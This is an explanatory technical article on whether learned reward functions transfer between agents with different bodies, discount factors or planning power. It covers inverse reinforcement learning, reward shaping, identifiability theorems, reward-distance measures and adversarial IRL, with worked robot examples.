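# Do learned reward models transfer between agents with different bodies or capabilities?

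## What a learned reward is, and what it means for it to transfer

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number assigned by a rule called the reward function. Programmers can write this rule by hand when the goal is simple, like the score in a video game. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for driving well or answering a question helpfully, so researchers instead train a reward model, which is a reward function learned from data, usually a neural network. The data come from the behaviour or outputs of a source agent. The target agent, which later maximises the learned reward, may differ from the source agent, with other limbs, a faster clock or a better planner. The reward transfers if maximising it still leads the target agent to do what people wanted.

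### A robot clearing a table

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. For example, a robot might have to move four plates from a table to a sink. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot and each plate are and which plates are broken. An action is something the robot can do, such as closing its gripper. The dynamics give the probability of each next state for every current state and action, so a shaky gripper means a higher probability that lifting a stack of plates will break some. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions.

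The reward function $R(s,a,s')$ gives a number to each step. In the general form that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use, the number can depend on the state $s$, the action $a$ and the state $s'$ that follows. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later, and the agent tries to maximise the expected value of the discounted total:

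$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Suppose people's true reward is +1 for each plate that reaches the sink whole and −5 for each plate broken. The robot can carry four plates one at a time without breaking any, which takes four trips. It can also stack all four and make one trip, with a 2% chance of dropping and breaking them all. With a discount factor of 0.9 per trip, the four trips are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44. Stacking is worth 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 20 = 3.52, so it is the best policy by a small margin.

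### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as finding the reward function that best explains the observed behaviour of an expert, called the demonstrator. In an early success they describe, researchers used flight recordings to infer an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features of the flight, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

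The simplest version assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. Real people don't, and a single slip can leave no sensible reward that fits the recording. The common repair is the entropy-regularised demonstrator, which chooses better actions more often but not always. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it by supposing that the demonstrator maximises its return plus a bonus for randomising among actions. The probability of each action then comes out as

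$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, including the value of later randomising, and $V(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The agent chooses an action about 2.7 times as often as one whose $Q$ is one point lower. Many papers multiply $Q$ by a number $\beta$, which is large for a nearly perfect demonstrator and near zero for one that acts almost at random.

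To fit the reward, the algorithm starts from a guess, computes how a noisy demonstrator with that reward would behave, and compares this behaviour with the recordings. If the real demonstrator breaks fewer plates than the simulated one, the algorithm lowers the reward for broken plates. It repeats these steps until the simulated behaviour matches the recordings. Gleave and Toyer show that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, this procedure is equivalent to choosing the weights that make the recorded behaviour most probable.

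The model is convenient because it gives every recording some probability. But it treats all suboptimal actions as random mistakes, and many human errors are not random.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can judge some behaviour that they can't easily demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape. Their method learns a reward from human judgements alone. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward that predicts these choices, while the agent trains on the network's current output. On simulated robot tasks, they collected about 700 human comparisons per task.

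The link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the total learned rewards of two clips, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points means 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who wins. They also assume that the rater answers at random 10% of the time, since people still make some errors even when the lead is huge. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

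The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' scores, so adding ten points to both changes no prediction. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the same preference model is standard for language models, where the two items compared are usually two answers to one prompt and the policy is the language model itself.

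### The claim that started the question

Ng and Russell (2000) set out the first IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They thought rewards were worth inferring because a reward describes a task better than a policy does, and they called it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition" of the task (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

The reason goes back to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). As Arora and Doshi explain his point, even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier action outcomes, can make a copied policy useless, because there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward still applies, and the new agent can work out a new policy from it. The table robot is a favorable case for this argument. Suppose a clumsier robot takes over the job and drops a stack 10% of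 the time. Stacking is now worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6, far below the 3.44 of single trips. A robot with the true reward would switch to single trips instead of copying the old policy and breaking a lot of plates.

The argument assumes that the agent has the right reward, but IRL may well recover a different one. Ng and Russell made this difficulty central to the same paper. The observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions, which always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since that makes every policy equally good. Arora and Doshi make a milder claim than the slogan. They say a learner can use the reward unchanged if it shares the demonstrator's environment and goals, and that the reward is still "a useful basis" if these differ mildly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement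 Learning*, treat it as an open question whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train another car in another city.

### How the target agent can differ

Changing an agent's body changes the dynamics and often the set of actions. The clumsy robot has the same actions as the steady one, but the probabilities of their outcomes differ. A robot with a suction cup in place of a gripper has different actions, and a reward model that scored gripper commands cannot meaningfully score those actions.

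Agents with the same body can differ in patience. If the steady robot discounts by 0.99 per trip instead of 0.9, four single trips are worth 3.94 and beat the stack. A change in speed often has the same effect as a change in patience. If a robot takes twice as long over each trip and discounts each second as before, its discount per trip falls to 0.81, four trips are worth only 3.00, and stacking is clearly better. To learn rewards from human raters, Christiano and colleagues add up the rewards in a clip without discounting, which they interpret as the rater not caring when things happen within the clip. The agent may still discount, but the mismatch is probably small for clips of a second or two.

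Agents also differ in power, meaning how well they search for behaviour that scores highly. More computation, better planning and greater intelligence all raise it. The definition of a Markov decision process doesn't include power, because it specifies the problem and not how well an agent solves it. The parameter $\beta$ in the noisy-demonstrator model represents power only roughly. The model makes errors less likely the more reward they lose, whereas a weak planner may never consider a whole strategy, such as stacking.

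### What "the same reward" can mean

Suppose a reward learned from the steady robot gives +1 for each plate delivered whole but wrongly gives 0 for each plate broken. The mistake is easy to miss because the steady robot hardly ever breaks anything. We add two more policies: leaving the plates alone, and sweeping all four towards the sink in one push, which breaks all of them half the time. The values below use a discount factor of 0.9.

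| Policy | Steady robot, true reward | Steady robot, learned reward | Clumsy robot, true reward | Clumsy robot, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a stack | 3.52 | 3.92 | 1.60 | 3.60 |
| One plate at a time | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep | −8 | 2 | −8 | 2 |

In the strictest sense, two rewards are the same only if their numbers are equal. The learned reward doesn't meet that standard, but the standard is stricter than necessary, because doubling every reward wouldn't change any decision. Neither would some less obvious changes, such as potential shaping, which adds the discounted change in some function of the state to each reward.

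A looser meaning of transfer is that both rewards rank policies in the same order. The learned reward also fails this test for the steady robot, because it ranks sweeping above doing nothing. It passes only the loosest test, that both rewards have the same best policy, which here is stacking.

Researchers have built measures on both of these looser meanings. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) counts two rewards as similar to the extent that their best policies agree. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues explain why the whole ranking can matter. If an agent is sure to find the best policy, the reward only has to get that policy right, but practical learning algorithms don't guarantee that the agent will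 find it. For example, a steady robot that had so far discovered only sweeping and doing nothing would start to sweep under the learned reward.

How much the data reveal about the reward also depends on the demonstrator. A perfect steady robot always stacks, which fits both rewards. A noisy one sometimes sweeps, and how often it does so depends on its reward. If it makes a single choice among the four policies with $\beta$ set to 1, it would sweep about one time in twelve under the learned reward and about five times in a million under the true reward. Enough recordings would therefore show which reward it had. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states the general result that, with unlimited data and a demonstrator that is noisy in the assumed way, IRL recovers a reward that ranks all policies as the true reward does.

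That guarantee holds for the source agent's dynamics and discount factor. Rankings and best policies depend on both the reward and the agent. In the right-hand columns of the table, the learned reward still ranks stacking first for the clumsy robot, at 3.60 against 3.44, although the true value of stacking is 1.60.

### Measuring transfer by the value lost

Arora and Doshi conclude that a learned reward should be judged by the difference in value between two policies, calculated with the true reward. Comparing the learned reward's numbers with the true ones can mislead, because very different numbers can produce identical behaviour, and a reward that is right almost everywhere can still produce very different behaviour. Counting the states in which the two policies choose the same action can also mislead, since one wrong action in a critical state can ruin the task.

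Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn this into a definition of transfer. Write $J_P(R, \pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$ and dynamics $P$. Let $R^*$ be the true reward, $\hat R$ the learned one, and $\hat\pi_P$ the policy that is best under $\hat R$ when the dynamics are $P$. The loss is

$$\text{loss}(P) = \max_{\pi} J_P(R^*, \pi) - J_P(R^*, \hat\pi_P)$$

The learned reward is $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of dynamics if the loss is at most $\varepsilon$ for every member of the set. The loss is zero for the steady robot and 3.44 − 1.60 = 1.84 for the clumsy one, which is more than half of what the clumsy robot could have achieved. The loss is meaningful only relative to the scale of the true reward, since doubling $R^*$ doubles the loss.

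In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's definition, $J$ includes the bonus for randomising, which guarantees that each reward has exactly one best policy. Without the bonus, several policies can tie for best, and the loss then depends on which one the agent picks. Their definition varies only the dynamics, but the same subtraction works when the target agent has a different discount factor.

The formula handles differences in power less well, because it assumes that the target agent finds the best policy under $\hat R$. A clumsy robot that cannot discover stacking would carry the plates one by one and lose no true reward, even though the learned reward is wrong. A better planner with the same body would discover stacking and lose 1.84. This is a small case of over-optimisation, in which raising the learned reward lowers the true reward.

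The calculation also requires the true reward, so, as Arora and Doshi point out, it can only be used in evaluations where the experimenter already knows that reward. Experimenters can easily arrange this in a simulated grid or a physics engine. For a real kitchen, or a language model's answers to the public, researchers have to use proxies such as success rates and human ratings.

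## Rewards that are equivalent for one agent and different for another

Enough recordings of a noisy table robot would have revealed the mistake in its learned reward, but other differences between rewards never show in an agent's behaviour. These differences are harmless while the same agent uses the reward, but they can make the worst policy look like the best for an agent with a different body.

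### Potential shaping

Programmers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, such as a point for each step towards the sink. Careless bonuses backfire. If stepping away from the sink costs nothing, a robot may earn more by walking back and forth than by delivering plates. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Pick any function $\Phi$ that gives a number, the potential, to each state. Then add to the reward for each step

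$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gets a bonus for moving to a state of higher potential and loses it when it leaves. Ng and colleagues proved that adding $F$ never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the dynamics. They also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated machine learning, restates in full. If an added function does not have the same form as $F$, then there are some dynamics and some original reward for which no policy that is optimal under the new reward is optimal under the original one.

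The proof that shaping is safe takes a few lines. Suppose the agent passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on. Its discounted bonuses add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so after $n$ steps the sum is $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$, and the first term goes to zero as $n$ grows. The return of every path from $s_0$ therefore changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, and so does the expected return of every policy. Since the agent cannot choose where it starts, the ranking of policies does not change.

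*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that single steps around a loop can earn positive bonuses, but looping gains nothing because the discounted sum of bonuses is the same for every policy. People sometimes summarise this as a loop earning no bonus, which is inaccurate. The argument requires the task to go on forever or end in an absorbing state, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states. If the task stops at a fixed time, the leftover term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ does not vanish, and an agent can gain reward by finishing in a state of high potential.

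### What a noisy demonstrator leaves open

Shaping helps programmers but makes it harder to infer a reward from behaviour. A perfect demonstrator can't reveal a shaping term, because the term doesn't change its best policy. One might hope a noisy demonstrator would reveal it, because its mistakes depend on the size of the rewards.

It doesn't. The entropy-regularised demonstrator satisfies $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. As Skalse and colleagues prove, shaping lowers $Q(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action. It therefore lowers $V(s)$ by the same amount, and the probabilities stay the same. To see that nothing else stays hidden when the reward depends only on the state and the action, write $Q$ as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and rearrange:

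$$R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(s,a)}\big[V(s')\big]$$

An observer with unlimited recordings knows $\pi$, and the method assumes that the observer also knows the dynamics $P$ and the discount $\gamma$. Only $V$ is unknown. Whatever number we assign to each state as $V$, the formula gives a reward $R$ that would produce exactly the demonstrator's behaviour. Two choices of $V$ give rewards that differ by $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is the difference between the two choices, so the behaviour identifies the reward only up to shaping. In a task with 100 states and 5 actions, this leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the 500 reward values.

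The expectation in that formula uses the demonstrator's dynamics, which causes problems when the body changes. The guarantee of Ng and colleagues covers all dynamics because $F$ depends on the next state, so the bonus changes when an action leads to a different state. A reward model that takes only the state and action as input stores the bonus as a fixed score, which is right only for the demonstrator's body.

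### Two buttons and two bodies

An example world has two states, X and Y. The true reward is 1 for each step that begins in Y and 0 for each step that begins in X. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent starts in X and has two buttons. In body 1, button a leads to Y and button b leads to X, from either state.

We can shape the reward with a potential Φ that is 1 on Y and 0 on X. For a step from X, the new reward is 0 + 0.9Φ(s′) − 0. For a step from Y, it is 1 + 0.9Φ(s′) − 1. Both equal 0.9 if the next state is Y and 0 otherwise. In body 1, the next state is Y exactly when the agent presses a, so the shaped reward is 0.9 for pressing a and 0 otherwise.

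No recording of body 1 can distinguish this reward from the true one. An entropy-regularised demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ presses *a* about 71% of the time under either reward. An IRL algorithm could therefore return either one, and either would work perfectly well for body 1.

In body 2 the buttons are swapped, so a leads to X and b leads to Y. An agent that maximises the reward "0.9 for pressing a" always presses a and never leaves X.

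| Body and policy | True value | Value under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Body 1, always press a | 9 | 9 |
| Body 1, always press b | 0 | 0 |
| Body 2, always press a | 0 | 9 |
| Body 2, always press b | 9 | 0 |

The agent gets a true value of 0 when it could have gotten 9. In body 2, the true and learned values of any policy add up to 9, so the learned reward ranks policies in the reverse of the correct order.

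A reward model that took the next state as input could have stored the same shaped reward as "0.9 for arriving in Y", which works in both bodies. The two versions give different rewards only for steps that never happen in body 1, such as pressing a and landing in X, so the data gives no reason to prefer the one that works in both bodies.

Knowing the demonstrator's deadline would help an observer identify its reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies entropy-regularised demonstrators that make a fixed number of decisions. It proves that, with deterministic dynamics and a single starting state, behaviour determines the total reward of every possible trajectory up to a constant. If the possible trajectories are varied enough, behaviour also determines the reward of every action in every state up to a constant. In the button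 example, suppose the observer knows that the demonstrator will press exactly ten times. The last press cannot affect any later reward, so a demonstrator that earns 1 in Y chooses the last button at random, while one that earns 0.9 for pressing a still presses a 71% of the time. This works only if the demonstrator plans around the deadline and the observer knows when it is, which seems a strong assumption for recordings of people.

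Kim and colleagues also show that chance can keep a demonstrator's behavior from revealing its reward. If every action is equally likely to lead to each state, the demonstrator acts at random even when one state is worth ten points more than the others, because no action makes that state more likely.

### Why no guarantee survives a change of dynamics

The buttons are an extreme case because the new body does the opposite of the old one. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove that much smaller changes are enough to rule out a guarantee. They assume finitely many states and actions, and unlimited data from a demonstrator that behaves exactly as the IRL algorithm supposes, and their result on new dynamics has a few further premises.

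Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and the action, which creates an ambiguity besides shaping. When an action has several possible outcomes, only the average reward over those outcomes affects the agent's choices. Raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for another therefore doesn't change the agent's behavior, as long as the average stays the same. They call this S′-redistribution, or redistribution for short. The term also covers any change to the reward for steps that cannot happen.

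The next premise is that redistribution leaves the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged. This holds for all three standard models of a demonstrator: perfect, entropy-regularised and Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes noisy choices but values each action as if it would act perfectly afterwards. Skalse and Abate expect the premise to hold for most other plausible models too, because redistribution does not change any policy's expected value.

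Finally, the target agent's dynamics must differ from the source agent's, but an arbitrarily small difference for one action in one state is enough.

Under these premises, some pair of rewards produces identical behaviour in the source agent but has different best policies for the target agent. Skalse and Abate also prove a stronger version, that whatever the demonstrator does, the rewards that fit its behaviour include two that rank the target agent's policies in opposite orders, which is as far apart as rewards can be.

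The table robot illustrates the proof. The true reward for carrying a stack is 4 if the plates arrive whole and −20 if they break. With a 2% chance of a drop, this averages 3.52. A reward of 3 for a whole stack and 29 for a broken one has the same average, since 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 29 = 3.52, so the steady robot would behave identically under both. If the chance of a drop rises to 3%, stacking averages 3.28 under the true reward, which is less than the 3.44 for single trips. Under the altered reward, stacking averages 3.78 because broken plates earn more than whole ones. A slightly clumsier robot trained on the altered reward would therefore keep stacking when it should make single trips.

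In general, the source agent's behaviour gives one equation for the rewards of an action's outcomes. The target agent's average reward for that action weights the outcomes differently, so the equation doesn't determine it. Skalse and colleagues prove this for any number of outcomes. If an action's outcome probabilities have changed, its average learned reward in the target agent can be any number. Even if only one action has changed, its reward can be large enough to outweigh the rewards of all other actions.

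However, rewards must be extreme to mislead an agent whose dynamics differ only slightly. The gap between the rewards for whole and broken stacks would have to be enormous to mislead a robot whose chance of a drop rises from 2% to 2.01%. A cap on the size of rewards, which the theorem does not include, would therefore limit the damage from a small change of body.

Skalse and Abate give the example of a robot on a grid whose edges wrap around. The source robot slips: when it tries to go right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and it slips in the same way in the other directions. The target robot always moves in the direction it chooses. One reward that fits this setup gives 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on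 the left. Trying to go right gives the slipping robot an average of 1 under both rewards, but it gives the precise robot 1 under the first and −1 under the second. Both rewards depend only on the positions before and after the move, not on the action, so hiding the action from the reward model doesn't solve the problem.

Hiding the next state from the reward model doesn't solve the problem either. Skalse and colleagues note that this rules out redistribution, because reward can no longer be moved between the possible outcomes of an action. But it doesn't rule out shaping. When the dynamics are deterministic, the current state and action determine the next state, so the reward model can still represent every shaping term, as happened with the two buttons. Making the reward depend only on the current state is more promising, but it works only under certain conditions.

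The theorem only rules out a guarantee that covers the worst case. A learned reward may still transfer well in practice because the learning algorithm happens to favour sensible rewards, a possibility Skalse and Abate discuss. If true rewards tend to be simple and the algorithm looks for a simple reward, only the ambiguity among simple rewards matters. I expect this to exclude the reward of 29 for broken plates. It wouldn't help with the buttons, because "0.9 for pressing a" is just as simple as "1 in Y".

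### A new discount factor

Skalse and Abate prove a matching result for agents that differ only in patience. They assume that shaping the reward with the source agent's discount leaves the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged, that the target agent has a different discount, and that the choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state. All three standard models of a demonstrator satisfy the first assumption, and any interesting task satisfies the third. As with new dynamics, the rewards that fit the behaviour then include some with different best policies for the target agent, and these can be as far apart as any two rewards can be.

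Their example has three states. An agent in the starting state can go directly to the final state or take a detour through a middle state. Adding 90 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracting 100 from the reward for leaving it doesn't change the detour's return at a discount of 0.9, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. The same changes lower the return by 9 at a discount of 0.99 and raise it by 9 at 0.81, the discount of a robot that takes twice as long over each step as one with a discount of 0.9. Scaling up both changes can make the distortion arbitrarily large, even between discounts of 0.9 and 0.901.

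This is awkward in practice. Skalse and Abate remark that reinforcement learning researchers tend to pick the discount somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to work out afterwards which discount produced a given policy.

Shaping and redistribution cause trouble under different changes:

| How the learned reward differs from the true one | New dynamics, same discount | New discount, same dynamics |
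|---|---|---|
| Shaping, in a reward model that sees the next state | Harmless | Can change the best policy |
| Shaping, in a reward model that sees only the state and action | Can change the best policy | Can change the best policy |
| Redistribution | Can change the best policy | Harmless |

### States the source agent never reaches

Skalse and Abate assume that the source agent can reach every state, so their theorems don't depend on gaps in its experience. Such gaps are a separate problem. Suppose a reward model is trained on data from a wheeled robot in a house with stairs, and a legged robot later uses it. The data contain nothing about the upper floor, so the model's output for states there depends on how the network extrapolates. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no guarantee is possible when the two agents can reach very different states.

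How much of the reward the demonstrations leave undetermined depends on the demonstrator. A noisy demonstrator tries every action now and then, so with unlimited data it visits every state it can reach. A perfect demonstrator also leaves the reward undetermined in states that it could reach but never visits. The learned reward in those states can take almost any value, as long as the steps leading there look bad enough to keep the demonstrator away. For instance, the reward could be huge inside a cupboard if the penalty for opening the door is larger. A robot that can reach in over the top would collect the reward without the penalty.

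With a realistic amount of data, a good noisy demonstrator isn't much better than a perfect one. The steady table robot sweeps the plates so rarely under its true reward that few datasets would include even one case.

A body also restricts which combinations of steps an observer can see. Kim and colleagues include the agent's physical embodiment among the factors that determine whether its reward is identifiable. If every trajectory that a body can take includes unlocking a drawer exactly as often as opening it, an observer can infer the combined reward for the two actions but not how much belongs to each. The split matters only when the reward is used for a robot that can unlock a drawer and leave it shut.

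### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues compare data sources by listing the changes to the reward that each one fails to reveal. They assume unlimited data from people or agents whose errors exactly match the model of their behavior.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same best actions |
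| A noisy demonstrator's action probabilities in every state | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; any change to steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Any change to impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips of any length | Rescaling and any change to impossible steps; in some tasks, any change that keeps zero at zero and the rewards in the same order |

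Of these demonstrators, the optimal one provides the least information about the reward, because its behaviour identifies the best actions but not how much worse the others are. Noisy behaviour is more informative, but only because the rate of each error depends on how much reward it loses.

Noisy comparisons of clips give the most information about the reward. In the model, a rater can compare a clip of a single step with an empty clip, whose reward is 0. The step's reward can then be calculated from how often the rater prefers it, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Comparisons of complete trajectories give less information because shaping subtracts the same amount from the total reward of every trajectory with the same start.

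Real comparisons fall short of this ideal. Raters usually see two clips of equal length and never an empty one, so adding a constant to the reward for every step would not change their choices. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on clip length to future work. They also stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise in raters' choices. If raters never made mistakes, their choices would reveal the order of the clips but not always the size of the gaps, which an agent that faces risks needs to know. For the table robot, stacking is the best policy if a broken stack scores −20 but not if it scores −30, though either score ranks a broken stack below doing nothing.

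For a single agent in a fixed environment, most of these differences hardly matter, because every source in the table except noiseless comparisons reveals enough to find a best policy. They matter more when the body changes. A rater who sees both whole and broken stacks can distinguish the true reward from the one that gives 29 for breakage, but the steady robot's behaviour alone isn't enough to tell them apart. So comparisons of clips could support transfer from the steady robot to the clumsy one, because the two robots face the same outcomes with different probabilities. Comparisons wouldn't help the agent with swapped buttons, because no clip of body 1 shows it pressing a and landing in X.

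Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each contains information about the reward that the other lacks. Within one environment, most sources leave out similar information, which is a reason to collect data from agents with different dynamics.

### Measuring the difference between two rewards

Researchers want to compare a learned reward with a reference without training an agent on each. Comparing the raw numbers doesn't work, because two tiny rewards with opposite signs are numerically close but rank all policies in opposite orders. A useful measure has to be unaffected by scale and shaping.

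Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in 2020 to measure the distance between two reward functions. EPIC first cancels any shaping by subtracting the average reward of steps out of the current state from each step's reward and adding the discounted average for the next state, up to a constant. These averages run over actions and next states without regard to the dynamics. EPIC then computes the distance from the correlation between the two adjusted rewards, which removes differences of scale. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for perfectly opposite ones.

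With the two buttons, the adjusted true reward depends only on the next state and the adjusted learned reward only on the button. Across all eight combinations of state, button and next state, weighted equally, the two are uncorrelated, and the EPIC distance is about 0.71. That figure describes neither body, because four of the combinations are impossible in body 1 and the other four are impossible in body 2. If the final correlation covers only the steps a given body can take, the distance is 0 for body 1 and 1 for body 2.

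*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, by Wulfe and colleagues, identifies a further problem that can make EPIC useless for comparing learned rewards. A learned reward model has no training data on impossible steps, so its scores for them can be arbitrary. These steps are harder to ignore when a reward model is transferred between bodies, because a step that the source agent could never take may be routine for the target agent, and a bad score for it is then dangerous. EPIC mixes such steps with others that no body will ever take.

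Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses an approximate model of the dynamics to cancel shaping, so it evaluates the rewards only on steps close to the training data. They tested it on an agent that dodges moving balls on its way to a goal and on a simulated arm that reaches for a target. For learned rewards, DARD was significantly better at predicting the trained policies' performance than the measures they compared it with.

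DARD's focus on realistic steps is a limitation when the body changes. With a model of body 1, it shows no difference between the rewards "1 in Y" and "0.9 for pressing a". A model of body 2 does show the difference, but using it requires scores for steps outside the training data. The comparison should include those steps here, because the new agent will take them and act on their scores.

Skalse and Abate use a family of measures called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which they define for one choice of dynamics and discount. STARC removes both shaping and redistribution. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy $\pi$, compute its value $V^\pi$ under the reward, and replace the reward for each step with

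$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

This is the advantage of taking action $a$ once instead of following $\pi$. STARC then rescales both rewards to a standard size and measures the distance between them.

Skalse and Abate prove that this distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward when the other is the true one, measured relative to the range of values that policies can achieve. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, but if the distance is large, some choice of policies incurs a large loss. EPIC also has an upper bound, but Wulfe and colleagues did not prove one for DARD. Any other measure with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

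The guarantee holds only for the dynamics and discount used to calculate the distance, so a test of transfer has to use the target agent's dynamics and discount. The STARC distance between "1 in Y" and "0.9 for pressing a" is 0 with body 1's dynamics, but with body 2's it is 1, the maximum, in the version that Skalse and Abate use for their theorems.

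## Restricting what the reward can depend on

In the two-button example, the learned reward failed in the new body because it depended on which button was pressed. A reward model whose only input is the current state can assign 1 to being in Y, which works in both bodies, but it cannot assign 0.9 to pressing *a*.

In that world, the restriction rules out all shaping except adding a constant to every reward. Suppose a state-only learned reward differs from the true one by shaping with some potential $f$. The learned reward can't depend on the button, so the shaping bonus in X must be the same for both buttons. Pressing *a* leads to Y and gives a bonus of $0.9f(Y) - f(X)$. Pressing *b* leads back to X and gives $0.9f(X) - f(X)$. These are equal only if $f(Y) = f(X)$, which makes the potential constant, so shaping adds the same number to every reward.

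### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on this idea, known as AIRL. It borrows its structure from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to detect them. In AIRL the fakes are steps taken by a policy in training, and the genuine items are steps from the demonstrator's recordings. The detecting network, called the discriminator, estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator:

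$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy gives to the action, which the algorithm can look up, and $f$ is a learned score. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect its steps.
2. Adjust $f$ so that the discriminator separates these steps from the demonstrator's more accurately.
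3. Improve the policy using the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log \pi(a \mid s)$.

The second part of that reward is a bonus for unlikely actions, so the policy maximises $f$ while randomising, like the noisy demonstrator in the earlier sections. Training ends when the policy matches the demonstrator and the discriminator does no better than chance. At that point $\exp f$ equals the demonstrator's action probability, so $f$ equals the action's advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$.

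The advantage is a perfectly good reward for the source agent. It is a bad one for anybody else, because it scores each action by how well that action worked in the old body. Fu and colleagues therefore split the score into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The reward term $g$ depends only on the state, and the term $h$ is a potential meant to capture the shaping. After training, the target agent receives only $g$. When the dynamics are deterministic, the advantage is $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which has the same form as $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$. Fu and colleagues prove that, if the true reward also depends only on the state, $g$ recovers it and $h$ recovers the value function $V$, each up to a constant. In the two-button example, $h$ is one point higher in Y than in X, and this difference, once discounted, accounts for the demonstrator's entire 0.9-point preference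 for button *a*.

### The condition on the dynamics

The general theorem has three premises: the true reward depends only on the state, the learned reward also depends only on the state and reproduces the demonstrator's policy, and the source agent's dynamics are "decomposable". If these hold, the best policy under the learned reward is also the best policy under the true reward, whatever the dynamics.

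Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. The proof repeats the button argument. All the states that can follow a given state must have the same potential, so linked states have the same potential, and when the dynamics are decomposable, all states do.

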